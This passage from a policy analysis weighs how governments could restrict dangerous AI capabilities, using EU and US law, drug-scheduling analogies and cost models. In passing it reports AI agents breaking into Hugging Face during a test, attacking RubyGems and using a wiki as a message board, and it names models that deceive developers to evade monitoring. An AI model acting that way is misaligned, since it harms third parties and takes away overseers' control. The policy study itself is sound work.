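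Article 93 is also vague about evidence. Before ordering a company to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The article does not attach that condition to withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". It also sets no time limit or standard for letting a model return. A company could therefore face the same uncertainty that Anthropic faced in June, although with better procedural protection. According to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, model makers have the rights that EU law gives to sellers of other products. These include a statement of reasons and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts.

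Capacity may limit the Commission more than the wording does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), fewer than the 40 inspectors who investigated illicit pill sales for the FDA in 1963. This comparison somewhat understates the EU's relative capacity, because it has far fewer companies to watch than America had pharmacies. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

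### American powers and proposals

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of models before release and gave nobody new power over models already in use. The Cato Institute argues that the review is not really voluntary, since a company that declines it has to expect retaliation through export controls or some other law. In December the White House's task force on AI went further and told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

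Three proposals in Congress would create a legal basis for reclassifying AI capabilities, but none is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for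 unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to emergency scheduling. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it passed, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the government could stop a model without having standards for judging it, much as Commerce did in June. Congress guarded against regulatory delay in 2000, when it told the Attorney General to schedule the sedative GHB. The drug would count as scheduled even if the Attorney General missed the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. A similar clause could make interim standards take effect automatically.

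As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals work by blocking a model. Blocking suits a decision made before release better than one about a model that millions of people already use for other things. The regulator would also need authority to order narrower measures, such as a classifier on one subject or access for approved users only.

Drug law usefully divides the decision by making the health department's scientific findings binding on the Attorney General. For AI, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI could take the scientific role. By Anthropic's account, they thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards. If their findings had been public and binding in June, Commerce would have needed either a different reason for its order or a shorter order.

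### Which incidents companies must report

A regulator can't weigh evidence it never receives. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it does not make clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed none about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a public library of code that programmers use in their software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). An attack on a shared code library could affect many more people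 than messages on a wiki, so the law's current wording does not reliably produce the most important reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more precise and narrower. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, an incident generally must cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, before it has to be reported. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

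The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because nobody knew of any harm from it. A federal draft from earlier in 2026, which later became the FRONTIER Act, dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out the deception cases. Combining the two definitions would give a regulator more warning than either does alone, but someone would have to read more reports about events that led to no harm.

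Companies can also report only what they can see, which leaves out open models running on an attacker's own machine. The best figures on drug abuse in the 1970s came from emergency rooms and medical examiners rather than drug makers. For hacking, the nearest equivalents are the security firms and national agencies that victims call. The EU has added channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build on other companies' models. A regulator would still have to work out which attacks involved AI and whether the AI made a difference.

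### The drug factors applied to finding software flaws

The eight scheduling factors in the U.S. Code (2011) can be adapted fairly easily to an AI capability. The table lists the adapted factors and applies them to AI's ability to find flaws in software, using the evidence available in late 2026.

| Drug factor | Version for an AI capability | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse | Harm that someone could do with it beyond what existing tools allow | High for the strongest models, but falls as open models catch up |
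| Scientific evidence of effects | Results of tests at a stated cost and with stated tools | Strong. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws. |
| State of knowledge | How well tests predict real attacks | Moderate. Many tests use simulated networks without active defenders. |
| History and pattern of abuse | Known misuse and how people went about it | Growing. Britain reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. |
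| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Number of victims, cost and recovery time | Unclear. Most recent attacks used old weaknesses. |
| Risk to public health | Risk to life and essential services | High, since hospitals, banks and power grids run on software |
| Tendency to cause dependence | How badly users would cope without it | Low for the public, high for security teams that rely on it |
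| Immediate precursor | Whether it leads directly to a more dangerous capability | Yes. The next step is writing code that exploits the flaw. |

On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the capability belongs in a strict class. But the regulator would reach the same conclusion about any model good enough to be useful for defence, because each improvement raises both the model's potential for abuse and its value to defenders, and the eight factors cover only the potential for abuse.

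Under drug law, regulators consider benefits in a separate step, when they decide whether a drug has an accepted medical use. This works tolerably well because the medical profession and a body of trials define what is accepted. Finding software flaws plainly has an accepted use too, so it would go in the equivalent of Schedule II, with access for vetted professionals. The harder problem is that a flaw report can protect or endanger everyone who uses the software, depending on who acts on it first, whereas a tablet treats only the patient who takes it. A regulator would therefore need to know how quickly defenders fix reported flaws, which has no equivalent among the factors used to schedule drugs.

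The precursor factor also covers too much. Hacking skill grows partly out of ordinary programming ability, as Moonshot's experiment suggested, so a regulator that restricted everything leading towards hacking would also restrict programming.

A regulator would also need to ask two questions that aren't on the drug list. The first is whether people can get the same capability elsewhere. In the simulated network attack, for example, the open model Kimi K3 got about halfway on average, and the best American models got much further. Restricting a hosted model could withhold only the steps that the open model can't complete, so a regulator should judge the danger of those steps alone. The second question is whether a restriction can be enforced, and for published weights it mostly can't.

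Whether a law can define dangerous capabilities well enough is also disputed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a flaw in SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger ones at programming. It was a new kind of model that does better when given more time to work on a question, so the amount of computing used in training had become a poor guide to ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a definition based on dangerous properties would be little better, because researchers disagreed about what those properties were and how to measure them.

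They propose that the law should apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, regardless of what their models are like. This is a sensible way to decide who must report incidents and admit inspectors, but the regulator would still need a test to decide which capability to restrict. Their objection to such tests is weaker for hacking than it was when they wrote in July 2025, because governments now run repeatable exercises with a known number of steps. It remains strong for properties such as a tendency to deceive.

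A workable rule for flaw-finding might therefore move the capability into a restricted class when independent testers show that a model, at a stated cost, completes attacks that no freely available model can. Vetted defenders would keep access. The testers would repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model came out, and the restriction would end when the difference disappeared. This rule would at least give a company a result it could check and dispute. It would also release capabilities as they became more common, since by then the restriction would be stopping very few attackers.

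### Would the US Constitution allow it?

The First Amendment makes it hard for the American government to block speech in advance, a practice known as prior restraint. An order to withdraw a released model could raise this issue because it would block answers the model has not yet given. Whether a model's answers count as speech is unsettled.

The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, Snuffle, and the government required a licence before he could publish it. A federal court agreed with Bernstein that software could be speech, but the appeal court's reasoning did not extend to object code, the form that machines run and people don't normally read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and binds no other court today. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's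 algorithms, and text that people write with the model, but not its weights.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat two kinds of restriction differently. A ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Rules on releasing weights or giving access to a hosted model would more likely count as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing system that courts allow if it has proper safeguards. Mark and Scher want governments to restrict dangerous AI, and no court has yet ruled on their optimistic prediction about licensing.

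If they are right, the most precise restrictions may carry the greatest legal risk. An order that blocks answers about one subject affects fewer users than one that withdraws a whole model, but it looks more like censorship because the government is choosing which answers people may receive. A restriction based on what the model can do to a computer network would be easier to defend than one based on a topic. The Cato Institute adds that officials have more reason to punish a disfavoured company when its product can express opinions.

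The other objection concerns the agency's authority to make the rule. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think AI licensing would need a new law for this reason. An agency that relied on the export statute for lasting control of American AI models would have a weak legal case, even if a court tolerated a brief emergency order. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so Congress would have to provide a faster procedure.

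A regulator can act quickly and still follow fair procedure if a hearing comes soon after the order. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. A similar AI law could let the regulator act the same day and exempt vetted defenders, but end the order after a few weeks unless the government justified it to a judge. Under such a law, Commerce could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12. To keep it offline into July, the department would have had to show what an attacker could do with Fable 5 that Kimi K2.7 did not already allow. The judge would have reviewed any secret evidence in private.

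## Should restriction wait until harm appears?

A regulator with clear legal powers still has to decide when to use them. Some writers on AI policy think a government should normally wait for evidence of harm before it restricts a model. Others want a regulator to review every powerful model before release. A third approach is to release a model to a few users first, widen access as evidence comes in, and keep the power to narrow it again.

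### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic early measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, quotes their objection that such measures "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". They also object that these measures limit people who are not directly responsible for the harm and bypass normal policymaking. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society. They call limits on access to dangerous capabilities "brittle" because such limits rely on a single chokepoint.

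Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore prepare for harm in advance, mainly by protecting potential victims rather than restricting the model. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for these defences. If a government delays restriction until harm appears and hasn't built the defences, potential victims have neither form of protection.

Other opponents of early limits doubt that anyone can predict the harm. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that developers with full access to their own models still can't eliminate hallucinations (false answers stated with confidence), so a government certificate of safety would give "at most a false sense of security". But if a model's harms can't be predicted, severe harm can't be ruled out.

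Early limits also have a cost. Fable 5's first biology filter, for example, mostly blocked questions that Anthropic later judged safe.

Gans (2024) models the argument mathematically in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Over two periods, full adoption of AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *µ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If society learned nothing from using AI, adoption would be worthwhile only when *b* exceeded the expected damage *µd*, so *µ* would have to be below *b/d*.

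In the model, however, people find out whether AI is harmful by using it. If they can stop, they pay for the damage only once. With a weight *δ* on the second period, the expected value of full adoption is *b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b*. This is positive when *µ* is below *(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)*. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own formula for the expected value gives a plus.)

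For example, let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and *δ* be 0.9. Learning raises the highest chance of harm at which adoption is worthwhile from 25 to 39 percent, because the first period also serves as an experiment. If society cannot reverse adoption, full adoption is best only up to a 15 percent chance of harm.

This case for adoption depends on use revealing the harm soon enough to matter. With amphetamine it did not, since after more than twenty years of sales experts still thought the drug was not addictive.

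### The case for review before release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for acting before release. They argued that developers may not know what a model can do, because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow and users discover others later. Safeguards can fail, since people keep looking for ways around them. Capabilities also spread quickly. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and by that December DeepMind had apparently developed a model that outperformed it on many tests. So if a government waits for harm, criminals may already have the capability by the time it acts.

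Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessments and outside testing before release. For the highest-risk models, they considered requiring a government licence to deploy the model, and perhaps to develop it. But they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023 and warned that premature rules could become outdated and hard to change. They also recognised that developers learn from release, and quoted Dario Amodei, who said, "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do.

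*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that clear evidence may arrive only after intervention has become more costly or less effective. For instance, a failure in an AI system connected to a power grid could quickly spread to other systems. The paper therefore suggests that regulators should sometimes act on interim test results.

Review can also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to study them to enter the market. By contrast, large AI companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Amphetamine's history partly supports the case for review, because its maker commissioned a safety study to get permission to advertise. But that study missed addiction, and reviewers get evidence only about the dangers they ask about.

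In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that Congress should make review mandatory and block any model that fails. Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical in August 2026, but says the hacking capabilities were real. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a score for each specific use of an AI system, arguing that regulators without such a check are "forced into reactive enforcement".

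Review at release can still come too late. Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes in an article carried by Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would leave those risks in place and keep the models hidden from independent experts for longer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development partly because a model can do damage before release.

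### Does AI need an FDA?

The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" in 2023. Kevin Hassett made a similar suggestion in 2026, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon softened it. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, also called for an approval process (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

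Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as required testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test thoroughly, and the tests give the regulator grounds for a decision. A company that will need approval for its next product also has a reason to behave well now.

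Carpenter and Ezell found that AI fits this system badly in several ways. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which makes it unclear when it has become a new product. Drug regulators know to look for problems such as liver damage and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has a complete list of the catastrophes AI could cause, let alone their probabilities. A company may also have models and tests that regulators never learn about.

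They concluded that the conditions for approval regulation might not exist yet but could develop. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and review before sale came three decades later. AI has moved somewhat closer to meeting those conditions since 2024, because government testers now run repeatable hacking exercises, but many other dangers still have no comparable test.

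Critics argue that the FDA is a bad example even for drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the heart drug propranolol as its main case. According to the essay, the FDA approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. The public blames the FDA when an approved drug does harm, but hardly anyone notices the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one.

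A fair comparison counts these deaths, but also the harm that review prevented by keeping out bad drugs. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States in the 1960s because an FDA reviewer held up its approval. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model lasts. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of research that would happen without the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision.

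Even so, the critics are right to worry about speed. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) reports that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Sexton, who wants mandatory review, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after Europe and Asia started using it. Long reviews also favour large companies, which can pay for compliance staff and survive a delay.

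The order against Fable 5 changed the debate by showing critics what could happen without an approval system. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason, and asked Congress for clear standards. The Cato Institute, which still opposes FDA-style approval, also wanted Congress to limit the government's power. Much of the remaining dispute is about who should apply the standards. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

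### A worked comparison

Suppose a regulator can let a new model go on sale now or hold it back for six months of tests. The numbers here are invented. The model would bring users $10 million a month in benefits. There is a 20 percent chance that it is seriously dangerous, and the tests would show for certain whether it is.

If the danger is not real, acting early deprives users of six months of benefits, worth $60 million. The chance that the danger is not real is 80 percent, so the expected loss is $48 million. The loss from waiting, if the danger is real, is the harm done before the regulator restricts the model, plus any harm the restriction can no longer undo.

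In one hypothetical case, a companion chatbot makes some users dependent and does $15 million of net harm a month. The regulator notices and restricts it after eight months, and the users recover. In another, a hacking model does $100 million of damage within weeks. By the time the regulator acts, attackers have copied the capability, and they go on to do another $400 million of damage.

| | Slow, reversible harm (chatbot) | Fast, irreversible harm (hacking model) |
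|---|---|---|
| Harm before restriction | $120 million | $100 million |
| Harm restriction cannot undo | $0 | $400 million |
| Total if the danger is real | $120 million | $500 million |
| Expected cost of waiting (20% chance) | $24 million | $100 million |
| Expected cost of acting early | $48 million | $48 million |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Act early |

The regulator should therefore wait to restrict the chatbot but hold back the hacking model. Acting early is better than waiting only if the chance of danger is above 33 percent for the chatbot, or above about 11 percent for the hacking model.

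Acting early can be better even when a harm is slow, because people may take a long time to notice it. If the chatbot's harm continued for more than 16 months, waiting would cost more than acting early. Acting early also makes more sense if the review is short. A two-month review would cost $16 million and be worthwhile even for the chatbot, but a 15-month review would cost $120 million, more than the expected harm from the hacking model.

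The example also assumes perfect tests. If they caught only half of real dangers, reviewing the hacking model would prevent $50 million of expected harm at a cost of $48 million, a net gain of only $2 million. Comparing expected costs also equates a small chance of disaster with a smaller but certain loss, though many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster.

### Releasing in stages

The regulator could instead limit access to vetted users, such as security teams, for the first six months. Suppose these users would get 40 percent of the benefits and could do only 2 percent of the harm, and that their use would reveal whether the danger was real. The expected cost for the hacking model would be about $31 million, compared with $48 million for holding it back. For the chatbot, it would be $29 million, slightly more than the $24 million for waiting until harm appears.

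The savings from staged release depend on who gets access first. If the first users were a random tenth of the public, with a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the harm, staged release of the hacking model would cost $53 million, which is worse than holding it back. But vetted users may not reveal the danger, since a few security professionals are unlikely to use a chatbot the way lonely teenagers will.

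Economists have also found reasons to release a risky technology gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If some uses could not be reversed after a disaster, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, because its potential damage grows with its abilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie in the future.

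In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far a company can expand a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result across a wide range of assumptions about what the company knows and wants, and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later. But in their model a technology can never shrink once it has grown, so the result supports caution during expansion and cannot show how valuable it is to be able to withdraw a technology later.

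Sexton's proposal combines staged release with mandatory review. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block or release it would be temporary and, where possible, reversible. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, relied more on acting after release. A licensed private auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that no one would have to decide before launch whether to block a model, and that companies would pay their own auditors.

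Staged release also requires the company to keep control of the model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues report.

### Where the sides part

The drug record gives reason to doubt that people will detect harm as quickly as supporters of waiting expect. The FDA often approves a medicine on condition that its maker carries out further studies. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. This is consistent with the FDA's long-standing weakness in overseeing drugs after approval. AI companies that host their models can monitor use much more closely, and OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. But researchers still can't say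 how much chatbots contribute to heavy users' loneliness. It is therefore reasonable to expect quick detection of a visible fault, but not of gradual dependence.

The two sides also imagine different kinds of damage. Critics of review often think of a hosted product that its maker can repair, while supporters worry about a successful attack or published weights. Both can be right about their own case, so a government could allow the sale of a hosted chatbot and monitor it, but require tests before a company publishes the weights of a strong hacking model.

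They also disagree about whether regulators will loosen rules that prove needless. An article in Lawfare warns that laws are hard to repeal and that a supposed policy experiment can become permanent. Carpenter and Ezell reply that governments have deregulated many fields. But their own example from medicine supports the warning, since European drug approval began with lighter rules than the American system and later became at least as strict.

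The cost of acting early depends heavily on how long a needless restriction lasts. In the worked example, the regulator lifts it after six months. If it lasted three years, the expected loss would be $288 million, nearly three times the expected harm from the hacking model. An expiry date would limit that loss, but lawmakers don't always let rules expire. Congress kept extending the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances.
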